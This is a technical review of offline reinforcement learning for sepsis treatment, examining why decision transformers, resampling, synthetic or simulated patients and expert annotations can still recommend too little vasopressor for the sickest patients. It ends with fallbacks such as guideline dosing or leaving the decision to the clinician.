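The argument for accepting these limits is that a hospital cannot safely test a bolder policy. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues make this case for children on ECMO, a group so small that an international registry recorded only 2,394 uses in 2021. Any new strategy would endanger a child whose life depends on current care. The researchers aim to improve cautiously on clinicians' decisions, and their policy disagreed with clinicians 71 per cent less than the unrestrained version did. It also had a higher estimated value than a model that only imitated clinicians, but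 that estimate again comes from fitted Q-evaluation, and agreement with clinicians is one of the two components of their summary score.

The argument for penalising or forbidding rarely logged doses is convincing for a zero dose in severe shock. Guidelines recommend a vasopressor, clinicians nearly always give one, and the only reason to withhold it is an estimated value that isn't based on any patient data. Copying clinicians is much safer than trusting that estimate. The argument is weaker for the decisions on which doctors might want advice, such as choosing between dose levels 3 and 4, or between more fluid and an earlier vasopressor. Clinicians differ on these choices and the medical evidence is poor, so matching average practice is little reason to think a treatment is right.

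Two comparisons that need little extra work would show how much a restrained policy has learned from outcomes. One is with a model that only imitates clinicians, which neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues included. The other is with the same algorithm trained on rewards shuffled among patients, so that they carry no information about treatment. If the policy trained on shuffled rewards still recommends the same high doses for the sickest patients, those doses come from the restraint alone.

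## Does conditioning on a good outcome fix it?

Conditioning on a good outcome means training a model to predict what clinicians did, then having it predict what they would have done for a patient who goes on to survive. The model never searches for the dose with the highest estimated value, so it avoids the error that makes an untried dose look attractive. But it mostly imitates clinicians, and unmeasured severity can still lower the doses it recommends. In the two main sepsis tests, one such policy raised its doses with severity, while a related one cut treatment as lactate rose.

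### How a decision transformer chooses a dose

The best-known method of this kind is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). A transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. The method turns each recorded episode into a repeating sequence of three items: the total reward still to come, the state and the action. For a sepsis patient, these are the eventual outcome, the measurements in one window and the dose given. During training, the network receives the recorded outcome and learns to predict the recorded dose.

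A new patient's outcome is not yet known, so the user enters the desired one. If survival is scored +1 and death −1, the user enters +1, and the network predicts the dose that similar patients who survived usually received.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out which policy this produces with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. If the desired outcome is survival, the probability of recommending dose $a$ in state $s$ is

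$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{survival}) = \pi_b(a \mid s)\;\frac{P(\text{survival} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{survival} \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the clinician policy, and the fraction is the survival rate after dose $a$ divided by the average survival rate in that state. If clinicians gave a dose 20 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of those patients survived compared with 50 per cent overall, the model recommends that dose 24 per cent of the time.

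In the invented severe state, all 200 patients received a high vasopressor dose, so the clinicians' probability of giving zero dose is 0. Conditioning on a good outcome leaves it at 0, whatever the rewards or starting values. If ten more patients each received a different unusual dose and one survived by luck, Q-learning would recommend that patient's dose. A decision transformer would give it a probability of only 1 in 81, because 80 of the 81 survivors received the usual treatment.

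Chen and colleagues conjecture that their method needs no added pessimism because it never maximises a learned value function. The method also learns from the outcomes of whole stays, so a wrong value for an untried dose cannot spread to earlier decisions.

However, the policy depends on how often clinicians chose each option as well as on how patients did. In the earlier example, treatment A led to a state with 40 per cent survival, and treatment B led to a state with a value of 1, which corresponds to 53 per cent survival. If clinicians chose each equally often, the model would predict B for 57 per cent of survivors and recommend it. If they gave A to 60 per cent of patients, the model would recommend A, even though patients are more likely to die after A.

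Another drawback of learning from whole stays is that excellent early treatment counts as part of a failure if the patient dies after a later mistake. Q-learning can combine one patient's good start with another's good finish, which researchers call stitching, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned methods generally cannot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the decision transformer's central limitation.

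### When few severe patients survive

If 200 patients share a very severe state and 10 per cent survive, the prediction for that state rests on 20 people. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a conditioned policy's average result can fall short of the requested one:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the lowest probability, across starting states, that a recorded patient achieves the requested result. $H$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. With 18 steps, 10 per cent survival and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the limit on the shortfall is 38.9. If survival earns 1 and death 0, the shortfall can never exceed 1, so the theorem provides no assurance for such patients.

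With so few examples, the network has to generalise from other survivors, most of whom were much healthier. In the invented hospital of 1,000 patients, 70 per cent of survivors had received no vasopressor, compared with 16 per cent of those who died. Survival is therefore associated overall with receiving no vasopressor, even though every severely ill survivor received one.

How much this matters depends on how many severe patients went untreated. Among the mild patients, the odds of having gone untreated were 4.75 times as high for survivors as for those who died. Suppose that 3 of the 200 severe patients also went untreated, and all 3 died. A simple network that applied the same factor to the severe patients would put the probability of zero dose among severe survivors at about 3 per cent, when the correct figure is 0. A policy that picks the most likely dose would still recommend treatment.

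The requested result can also be unrealistic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that a model asked for a return far above any in the records must extrapolate, and nothing in training constrains its answer. Survival is rarely that extreme a request, since some very ill patients do survive, but a 30-point fall in SAPS II within four hours might be. Chen and colleagues found that their model could sometimes exceed the best recorded score in a video game when asked, but a hospital has no safe way to test whether a model could do the same with vasopressors.

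Luck causes a further problem when the outcome has more than two values. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling task in which one action always earns 1 and the other two are gambles. When the model is asked for a return of 1, it chooses one of the gambles a third of the time, because that gamble sometimes returns 1, even though it loses 2.5 on average. More data would not fix this. In the paper's experiment, the decision transformer averaged −0.02, while conservative Q-learning found the safe action and earned 1. A sepsis model asked for a large fall in severity could favour a dose that occasionally produces one and otherwise does harm.

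### Unmeasured severity

Conditioning also weakens one advantage of imitation. In the earlier example of hidden severity, the drug helped, but only 45 of the 100 treated patients survived, compared with 74 of the 100 untreated patients.

Plain behaviour cloning predicts treatment half the time, but 62 per cent of the 119 survivors had received no drug. A decision transformer that picks the most likely dose for a survivor therefore recommends no drug for everyone, as Q-learning did. The decision transformer protects only against recommending doses that clinicians did not give.

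### The Medical Decision Transformer

Abdul Rahman and colleagues adapted the method to sepsis using MIMIC-III. Their Medical Decision Transformer receives target acuity scores as well as the desired final outcome. Survival is known only at the end of a stay, so the acuity targets give the model a nearer goal. A clinician can also use them to specify how much short-term improvement to aim for.

The model's recommended doses rose with SAPS II, as clinicians' doses did, although it recommended zero doses more often than clinicians gave them. Gottesman and colleagues described a different pattern in 2018. The rise is weak evidence for conditioning, though, because a model that copied clinicians without outcome information should also recommend higher doses for sicker patients.

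Abdul Rahman and colleagues note that their model imitates clinicians because more than 91 per cent of the patients survived. By the formula, in a state with 91 per cent survival, conditioning can multiply the probability of a dose by at most 1/0.91, or 1.10, so the model's choices stay close to the clinicians'. Where only 40 per cent survive, the factor can reach 2.5. Conditioning can therefore change the recommendation most for the sickest patients, but the data also contain the fewest survivors to learn from in that group.

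To compare policies, they used a learned model of how patients respond to treatment and estimated each patient's final severity score. Lower scores are better. The estimates for the high-severity group were:

| Policy | Estimated final score |
|---|---|
| Plain decision transformer | 40.06 |
| Behaviour cloning | 40.29 |
| Medical Decision Transformer | 40.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.03 |

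The first three differ by only 0.29 points, which is little evidence that either conditioning or target acuity scores helped these patients. The plain version also did better with half the data. The scores can't be conclusive, because the patient model was trained on the same kind of records as the policies and has the same gaps.

### Conditioning or imitation?

With a reward based only on survival, the formula describes behaviour cloning trained only on survivors. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this equivalence on simulated robots. They discarded the unsuccessful or low-scoring episodes and trained a small ordinary network to copy the rest. It beat the decision transformer on seven of nine movement datasets, with an average score of 78.2 compared with 75.4. On two tasks where the robot either succeeded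 or failed, its average success rate was 89 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the decision transformer. In a hospital where 91 per cent of patients survive, discarding the deaths would remove only 9 per cent of the stays, so the resulting policy should usually be close to one trained to copy clinicians on every stay.

Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that the decision transformer has an advantage when data are scarce. With plentiful data, copying the best 10 per cent of the records did as well. With only 1 per cent of the usual video-game data, the decision transformer scored 267.5 on the game Breakout, and copying the best tenth scored 28.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that it generalises better because it also learns from the less successful episodes. Survivors of severe sepsis are also scarce, so a sepsis model might benefit too. But most of the additional patients it would learn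 from are mildly ill, and they usually received no vasopressor.

Comparisons on sepsis records give conflicting results on whether conditioning helps. In *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment*, Tamboli, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated 33.4 per cent survival for a decision transformer and 43.5 per cent for behaviour cloning trained only on survivors. They used a mortality classifier to make these estimates from the patients' predicted states. The low figures cast doubt on the evaluation, because both methods largely copy clinicians, and most of the study's MIMIC-III patients survived under their clinicians' care. Tamboli and colleagues' own method reached 97.39 per cent, but they had trained it with feedback from the same classifier.

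*ClinSDT* reports a large advantage for conditioning among the sickest patients, measured by the predicted fall in SAPS II over ten steps (higher is better).

| Policy | High-acuity group, MIMIC-III | High-acuity group, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.39 | 0.34 |
| Plain decision transformer | 12.96 | 2.48 |
| Ordinary Q-network | 13.17 | 1.97 |
| *ClinSDT* | 17.74 | 0.76 |

The comparison favours the decision transformer by giving it information that would be unavailable in practice. Its target return came from each test patient's own record and contained information about how much that patient went on to improve, which behaviour cloning did not receive. The study also scored each method with a different forecaster, and it states that the results are not on a shared scale. The ordinary Q-network, the type of policy most exposed to extrapolation error, scored slightly higher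 than the decision transformer on MIMIC-III, so a high score here is not evidence of safe dosing.

A more direct test would be to run a trained decision transformer twice on the same severely ill patients, conditioning once on survival and once on death. If the recommended doses hardly changed, imitation would explain them. If they did change, researchers would still need to check whether the model learned the doses it recommends for survival from severely ill survivors or from healthier patients.

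### An audit with altered measurements

Ren and Liao tested two models in August 2026 by changing patients' measurements and recording how the recommended doses responded. They call the first a Medical Decision Transformer, but it has no target acuity scores and is essentially the plain Decision Transformer with continuous doses. It receives past doses as well as past measurements. The second, the Historical Causal Transformer, does not receive past doses. It learns partly from estimated values and uses conservative Q-learning as a safeguard.

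Standard measures favoured the first model. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the second, and its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation was also slightly higher, at 65.29 compared with 63.43. The three tests on MIMIC-III favoured the second:

| Change to the measurements | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to creatinine | Average dose change of 0.060 | Average dose change of 0.032 |
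| Lactate set to 15 increasing levels | Treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered; correlation −0.67 | Treatment rose by about 10%; correlation +1.00 |
| Blood pressure lowered, alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | Vasopressor response about the same in both cases | Stronger vasopressor response in the combined case |

The creatinine test is the least informative. Ren and Liao chose creatinine as a measurement that should not affect these doses, but it reflects kidney function, which clinicians may reasonably consider when giving fluid.

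The blood pressure test is closer to the problem of under-dosing because it measures only the vasopressor. Ren and Liao repeated it on MIMIC-IV without retraining the models. The first model recommended less vasopressor for low pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low pressure alone, while the second model again recommended more. MIMIC-IV is a limited outside test because it comes from the same hospital.

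Ren and Liao attribute the fall in treatment at high lactate to records of dying patients whose clinicians had withdrawn life support. Conditioning on survival should protect against this. In the earlier end-of-life example, clinicians stopped the vasopressor in 60 per cent of very severe patients, but every survivor had stayed on it, so a model correctly conditioned on survival would always continue the drug.

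The first model may have failed because the researchers did not enter survival as the desired outcome, but they do not state which outcome they used in the tests. If they entered each patient's recorded outcome, the model was correctly predicting lower doses for some of the patients who died. If they entered survival, the network may have relied on what it had learned from healthier patients. Applying the factor of 4.75 from the mild patients would raise the predicted probability of stopping from 60 to about 85 per cent.

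### Limits of the lactate test

The lactate test does not show that the first model cut vasopressors. Ren and Liao measured treatment as the square root of the squared fluid dose plus the squared vasopressor dose. Suppose that, on their scale, the fluid dose falls from 3 to 2.4 and the vasopressor dose rises from 1 to 1.2. Total treatment falls by 15 per cent even though the patient receives 20 per cent more vasopressor. Plotting the two doses separately would show whether the model cut vasopressors.

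The altered patients may also be unrealistic. Ren and Liao held lactate at each level for the whole 24-hour input and left everything else unchanged, although in real patients lactate usually changes with other measurements. The levels ran from two standard deviations below the average to five above it. Lactate values are usually skewed, so the lowest level could be below zero. Ren and Liao acknowledge that changing one measurement alone is a simplification.

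This affects the first model more because it also receives the past doses, which the test left unchanged. A patient with a day of very high lactate and almost no treatment looks like someone whose clinicians had decided against treating. The model may have continued that pattern instead of responding to the lactate. The second model doesn't receive past doses, so its input didn't contain this mismatch between lactate and treatment.

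Ren and Liao trained each model five times but report the lactate and blood pressure results only for the run with the lowest prediction error. They say variation between runs needs further study. The lactate test covers only MIMIC-III.

The second model's training also favoured higher doses directly, because errors in imitating clinicians counted 21 times as much for doses above 0.01 as for smaller ones. Suppose that, as lactate rises, clinicians withdraw treatment from some patients, so the share receiving a drug falls from 60 to 40 per cent, while the average dose among those still treated rises from 1 to 1.15. The next table shows the dose that minimises the squared error with and without the extra weight.

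| Training | Dose at low lactate | Dose at high lactate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors count equally | 0.60 | 0.46 | −23% |
| Non-zero doses count 21 times | 0.97 | 1.07 | +11% |

The weighting alone reverses the trend in this example, and it uses no information about who survived. A model trained this way could recommend more treatment as lactate rises only because its training gives little weight to untreated patients.

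Ren and Liao credit the improvement mainly to leaving out past doses, along with the weighting of rare treatments and conservative Q-learning. They did not test these changes separately, so the audit cannot show which one mattered. Retraining the first model without past doses, and then again with the extra weight on non-zero doses, would separate two of the most likely causes.

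## Can resampled, synthetic or simulated patients fill the gap?

Resampled patients cannot fill the gap, because every copy has the same treatment and outcome as the original. Synthetic and simulated patients can fill it only with outcomes based on a researcher's or a model's assumptions, and the policy's recommended dose then depends on those assumptions. Experts can supply outcomes from knowledge outside the records. Their answers are more useful for judging a zero dose in severe shock, where a rough answer is enough, than for choosing between two high doses.

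| Approach | What it adds to the records | Source of the outcome for an untreated severe patient |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Extra copies of recorded patients | None, unless the records contain such a patient |
| Synthetic records | New patients from a model that imitates the records | The model's extrapolation from other patients |
| Simulated physiology | Patients whose condition changes by written or learned rules | The rules |
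| Expert annotation | Estimates of what another treatment would have done | The expert's knowledge |

### Copying rare records

If a researcher includes each of the 200 patients in the invented severe state ten times, the state has 2,000 patients, all on a high vasopressor dose, of whom 1,200 died. The high dose is still worth −3, and there are still no patients who received zero dose. The additive network's estimate for zero dose is still 1.5, because the averages it fits have not changed.

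Copying severe patients' records does help when a network fits those few patients poorly because mild ones dominate its training. Nambiar and colleagues used resampling for a related problem, fearing that conservative Q-learning would recommend the lowest level of both drugs too often. That treatment made up 27.1 per cent of windows in their sepsis data, while the least common treatment made up 1.9 per cent.

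They resampled by treatment, using the average number of windows per treatment, $\sigma$, and a setting $K$. Undersampling reduces every treatment with more than $K\sigma$ windows to $K\sigma$, and oversampling raises every treatment with fewer to the same number. A combined version gives every treatment exactly $\sigma$ windows. If $w_a$ is the factor by which this changes the share of treatment $a$, the conservative penalty in state $s$ becomes

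$$\alpha \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\big(\mu(a\mid s) - w_a\,\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the clinician policy, and $\mu$ gives most weight to treatments with high Q-values. Training makes this sum small, so it pushes a Q-value down when the bracket is positive. Setting $w_a$ above 1 relaxes the penalty on a rare treatment, and setting it below 1 tightens the penalty on a common one. But if clinicians never gave treatment $a$ in state $s$, then $\pi_b$ is 0 and $w_a$ has no effect.

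The table shows the sepsis results, with the spread across three training runs. The estimated values come from weighted importance sampling and use a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 0.095 ± 0.038 |
| Conservative, $\alpha$ = 1 | 30.1% | 0.175 ± 0.018 |
| Conservative, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 31.3% | 0.203 ± 0.075 |
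| Conservative, undersampling | 28.0% | 0.191 ± 0.053 |
| Conservative, oversampling | 28.5% | 0.180 ± 0.044 |
| Conservative, combined | 25.3% | 0.210 ± 0.035 |

The combined version scored highest, but its lead over the version that only weakened the penalty was 0.007, far less than the spread between runs. The scores also look doubtful. Unless the discounting was heavy, a score of 0.095 would mean that only about 55 per cent of patients survived under their clinicians, compared with 87 per cent of the MIMIC-III patients in Raghu's 2017 study.

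The change in doses is clearer. Resampling made the policy recommend the highest levels of both drugs more often, and had a larger effect than weakening the penalty. Nambiar and colleagues do not report these recommendations by severity, so it is unclear whether the policy recommended the higher doses for patients with a SOFA score of 18 or for those with a score of 4.

In their diabetes data, the combined version raised the share of visits with high blood sugar at which the policy intensified treatment from 37.8 to 76.1 per cent. The policy also broke safety rules more often. For example, its compliance with a rule against giving sulphonylureas, a class of glucose-lowering drugs, to patients over 70 fell from 98.7 to 93.1 per cent.

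Resampling can also disguise how little evidence a treatment has. The combined version multiplied the share of the rarest sepsis treatment by 23.69, so one window from one patient who happened to survive appears about 24 times, enough to pass a rule that requires more than 20 examples. Researchers who use a minimum count should apply it before resampling. The reported starting share of 1.9 per cent may be a misprint, because 25 equal shares are 4 per cent each and the treatment must therefore have started at about 0.17 per cent. The same calculation matches the diabetes figures.

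### Borrowing from each drug separately

Factored action spaces add no patients, but they get more out of the existing ones. The network in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, which adds a value for fluid to a value for vasopressor, has to learn only ten values per state instead of 25:

$$Q(s,a) = q_{\text{fluid}}(s, a_{\text{fluid}}) + q_{\text{vaso}}(s, a_{\text{vaso}})$$

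Both terms depend on the patient's state, so the vasopressor can help severe patients and harm mild ones, which the additive network in the earlier example could not represent. Suppose that in one state the records give these values:

| | Small fluid volume | Large fluid volume |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor level 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Vasopressor level 4 | Never given | −1 |

With a large volume of fluid, the value of vasopressor level 4 is 1 higher than that of level 3. The network applies the same difference to a small volume, which gives the missing combination a value of 2. Its estimate of $q_{\text{vaso}}(s, 0)$ is still a guess if no patient in the state went without a vasopressor.

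The paper proves that the sum is exact if each drug acts on its own part of the patient's condition, the reward is the sum of a reward for each part, and the policy chooses each drug based on that drug's part alone. The sum can also be exact when these conditions don't hold, but researchers cannot check that without knowing the drugs' true effects.

An inexact sum may still lead to the right treatment. In a one-step example where two treatments have equal benefits on their own, the method still finds the best choice if giving both is no worse than giving one. The method is unsuitable for two drugs that each raise blood pressure alone but lower it together. For sepsis, the paper argues that fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure by different mechanisms and probably interfere little with each other.

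In a sepsis simulator with records from random treatment, the factored network outperformed an ordinary one when both were trained on fewer than 5,000 simulated patients. With more patients, the ordinary network overtook it, because extra data reduce random error but not the error from the factored network's wrong assumption. When the records never contained the best treatment combination, the ordinary network did poorly even with many patients, and the factored one did better.

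The paper then applied both versions to 19,287 MIMIC-III patients, using batch-constrained Q-learning. The ordinary version almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid in four hours. The factored version recommended such volumes more often, as clinicians did. These volumes usually go to critically ill patients, so the factored version recovered intensive treatment that the ordinary version had mostly left out. However, clinicians did give fluid in those volumes, and the comparison covers the whole test set, not just the sickest patients.

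### Fifty invented patients

Invented patients can fill the empty cell for severe patients who received no vasopressor. Suppose a researcher adds 50 such patients and assumes that a fraction $m$ of them died. With rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death, the estimated value of zero dose is then $15(1 - 2m)$.

| Assumed mortality without the drug | Value of zero dose | Value of high dose | Recommended dose |
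|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −12 | −3 | High |
| 60% | −3 | −3 | Tie |
| 40% | 3 | −3 | Zero |

The recommendation switches at 60 per cent because that is the mortality of the treated patients. In a table of Q-values, five invented patients have the same effect as 5,000 if the same share die, so the researcher has in effect chosen the policy by choosing $m$.

The number of invented patients does matter in a network that shares what it learns between patients. The additive network averages the drug's apparent harm in mild patients with its benefit in severe ones. With 50 invented patients and 90 per cent mortality, it still scores zero dose about 1.7 points above the high dose, and it switches to the high dose only with more than 120 invented patients. A correct assumption can therefore fail to correct the policy if the network is too rigid or there are too few invented patients.

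### Synthetic records

Researchers usually generate the new patients with a model. The simplest method, according to *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to train a generative model on the records and sample from the learned distribution. A model that reproduces the records faithfully generates no untreated severe patients, and if it generates some anyway, it has to extrapolate their outcomes. If it extrapolated from mild patients, as the additive network did, it would give a mortality of 45 per cent, which is below the switching point, so the synthetic patients would reinforce the original error.

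In *The Health Gym*, Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022) built synthetic records of sepsis from 2,164 MIMIC-III patients and of acute low blood pressure from 3,910. They wanted data that researchers could share without exposing real patients, and aimed to match the distributions, correlations and trends in the real records. Synthetic data that met this aim would have the same gap as the real data.

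Their sepsis data also make it hard to distinguish no vasopressor from a low dose. The median dose is 0.0002 micrograms per kilogram per minute, far too small to be a treatment, whereas the usual dose in real records is exactly zero. A researcher would have to choose a cut-off before measuring how often a policy withholds the drug. The data leave out the SOFA score, which researchers must calculate from the other variables.

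In 2026, *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* added synthetic records directly to its training data. Its generators produce examples of fluids alone and vasopressors alone, which were rare in the combined MIMIC-III and eICU data. For severe patients, these records mostly add more examples of the treatments clinicians already gave. One generator takes treatments and rewards from the existing data and generates only the patient's next state, so it adds no new evidence on who would survive without treatment.

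The system's recommendations matched clinicians' decisions for 83 per cent of treatments. Its reinforcement learning component alone identified only 15 per cent of the cases in which clinicians gave just fluids, even with the synthetic records added. The paper compares different algorithms but not training with and without synthetic records, so the effect of the records is unknown. The system also refers patients in its high-risk group to clinicians, so its policy is not tested on the very sickest.

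### Training inside a patient model

A patient model predicts how a patient's condition will change after a given treatment. An algorithm can train on it using doses that would be unethical to try on real patients. Some models follow rules that researchers wrote. In the simulator used to test factored action spaces, vasopressors change blood pressure with set probabilities, and a patient dies once three vital signs are abnormal. Those rules determine how much harm withholding vasopressors does in the simulator, so such simulators are good for testing algorithms but a poor basis for choosing real doses.

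Other researchers learn the rules from hospital records. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh trained a network on data from the patients in the 2017 study to predict how their measurements would change over the next four hours. They started from a copy of the clinicians' policy and improved it in small steps on simulated stays of ten four-hour windows. The network's predictions got worse as the simulated stay got longer, and were less accurate for patients with low or high SOFA scores.

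They therefore tried handing some patients back to clinicians. The clinicians' average reward in the records was 9.90.

| Low SOFA | Medium SOFA | High SOFA | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Learned | Learned | Clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Clinicians | Learned | Clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Learned | Clinicians | Learned | 7.63 | 7.58 |
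| Clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians | 10.2 | 9.87 |

The two rows differ only in who treats the sickest patients, and both estimates are higher when clinicians do. A third estimate, based on Q-values alone, hardly differed between the rows. The two higher estimates fit the idea that training on a learned model does not produce good treatment where the model lacks data. The evidence is weak, because importance sampling excludes most long, severe stays and the scores do not show whether the learned doses were too low or too high.

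*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) combines a learned model with a search. From each recorded state, the model predicts several possible next states, and the search follows the most likely ones, always choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value. Like other methods that take a maximum, this search tends to select treatments that the model wrongly predicts will work. To limit this, the researchers also trained the policy to imitate clinicians.

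Three intensive care consultants recommended doses, each with a range of uncertainty, at points in ten MIMIC-III stays. The new policy's vasopressor dose lay within a consultant's range 64 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the AI Clinician of 2018 and 70 per cent for the dose actually given. For the AI Clinician, 23 per cent of vasopressor doses lay outside all three ranges. Judging by the percentages, the test probably covered only about 30 decisions, and the results do not separate doses that were too low from doses that were too high. The same exercise would be a good test for under-dosing if it included more patients in severe shock and reported the direction of each disagreement.

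Newer systems rely more heavily on learned models. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language-model agent on a patient model that was built from 20,092 MIMIC-IV stays and predicts both the next measurements and the eventual outcome. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the best simulated return among the methods it compared, after training on 5,000 MIMIC-III patients. However, its discount factor of 0.7 reduces a reward 17 steps away, about the average length of its records, to 0.2 per cent of its full value, so a high return is weak evidence about survival.

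The review *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a wrong simulator can amplify the bias in the records. An agent that practises thousands of times on a model that predicts 45 per cent mortality without vasopressors will reliably learn to withhold them.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Clinicians know things about untreated shock that the records do not contain. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking clinicians to estimate the outcome of a treatment the patient did not receive. The paper uses these estimates, called counterfactual annotations, to evaluate policies, but they could also fill gaps in the training data.

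Adding each answer as a new patient would distort the evaluation. In the invented hospital, 200 of the 1,000 patients are severe. If experts annotated only those 200 and the researcher added the answers to the data, severe patients would make up 400 of 1,200, or 33 per cent instead of 20. Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations. When every alternative treatment has an annotation and all weights are equal, a patient contributes

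$$\hat v = \pi_e(a\mid s)\,r + \sum_{\tilde a \ne a} \pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)\,g^{\tilde a}$$

to the estimate for a single decision. Here $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, $r$ is the recorded reward for treatment $a$, and $g^{\tilde a}$ is the expert's estimate for another treatment $\tilde a$. If the policy withholds the drug from a treated severe patient, only the expert's estimate counts. With correct answers for all treated patients, the no-treatment policy's estimated mortality would be the true 22 per cent, not the misleading 5 per cent from importance sampling.

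Clinicians' answers must be right on average and, for a sequence of decisions, must assume that the new policy continues afterwards. A clinician asked about four hours without norepinephrine would naturally assume that a colleague would start it in the fifth hour, which makes a policy that never starts it look too safe. Tang and Wiens measured the effect of this mistake in a sepsis simulator, which also supplied the annotations. Errors are measured on the same scale as the rewards, and a rank correlation of 1 means that the method put the policies in the correct order.

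| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.596 |
| Annotations added as new patients | 0.128 | 0.089 |
| Weighted, assuming the new policy continues | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Weighted, assuming usual care continues | 0.070 | 0.961 |
| Weighted, usual care, then corrected | 0.028 | 0.979 |

The correction in the last row uses a patient model built from the records. It would be least reliable for untreated severe patients, because the records don't include any.

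Experts can also be wrong. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that flawed annotations can make an evaluation worse than having none, and that consistent bias does more damage than random disagreement. Its most robust method uses the annotations only to train the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate. The paper proves that this estimate is right on average even with biased annotations, if the clinicians' treatment probabilities are known and clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy recommends. Clinicians never gave a zero dose in the severe state, so the second condition fails and the experts' bias passes into the estimate.

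Annotating everything would also be impractical, because a study of 18,000 patients with 13 windows each and 25 possible treatments would need about 5.6 million annotations. Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, therefore used language models to predict blood potassium and sodium after different doses in MIMIC-IV patients outside intensive care. The annotations improved evaluations most when the new policy differed greatly from the recorded one, but adding more eventually stopped helping.

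The researchers could check the models' accuracy only for doses that patients had received. Potassium is also an easier problem than shock, because patients respond to it fairly predictably and a blood test shows the result within hours. Stronger language models may predict better, but nobody can check their predictions for untreated severe shock against these records either.

The expert's estimate may not need to be precise for that question. If 60 per cent of treated patients die, the expert only has to judge whether more than 60 per cent would die without a vasopressor. An estimate of 80 per cent when the true figure is 95 still leads to the right recommendation. Choosing between vasopressor levels 3 and 4 is much harder, because mortality might differ by only two or three percentage points, and two clinicians could easily disagree by more than that.

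## What should a system do when the records cannot answer?

In severe shock, the system should make no dose recommendation and leave the clinician to treat the patient by the guideline. To do that, it has to detect that the patient is unlike those in the records, and the methods for detecting this tend to fail for the sickest patients. When they fail, only the clinician can stop a bad recommendation. Clinicians catch most extreme doses, but they may miss one that is moderately too low.

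### Zero is a dose

A system with nothing to recommend must not output zero. For a patient already receiving norepinephrine at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, "no change" continues the infusion, "zero" stops it, and "no recommendation" leaves the choice open. The three are easy to confuse in software. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2018) numbers its 25 treatments from 0 to 24 and calls treatment 0, which gives neither drug, "no action". If a program using this numbering stored a missing answer as 0, its output would be a recommendation to stop both drugs.

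In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) treated withholding treatment as a hazard. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four dangerous decisions against which to test the AI Clinician. One was giving no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour to a patient with low blood pressure. Clinicians had made this decision in 53.7 per cent of the 29,089 MIMIC-III records with a mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg.

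Untreated low blood pressure is common in the records. But the untreated patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so clinicians may have been tolerating low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. A system that looked only at blood pressure would find thousands of untreated patients and classify a zero dose as well represented in the records, even for someone with a SOFA score of 18.

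Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records. The new policy made 12 per cent fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians, compared with 6 per cent fewer for the original. It also recommended low vasopressor doses more often. The penalty applies only to decisions that clinicians made, so it adds no information about a zero dose that none of them tried. A rule that checks the final recommendation would cover that case too, for example by blocking a zero vasopressor dose when blood pressure is below 55 mm Hg. Experts would have to choose the cut-off, since medicine has no agreed definition of low blood pressure.

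### Four fallbacks

| Fallback | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' usual dose, estimated from the records | Clinicians treated similar patients, and treated them well | The estimate drifts towards the zero that is common in milder patients, or copies the withdrawal of life support |
| The guideline | The patient has the problem that the guideline addresses | The guideline's target is wrong for this patient |
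| A range of doses | The system can rule out the bad ones | A rarely tried dose stays in the range because so little is known about it |
| No recommendation | A clinician is present and has time to decide | The system is silent in the hardest cases, or staff take a blank to mean no drug |

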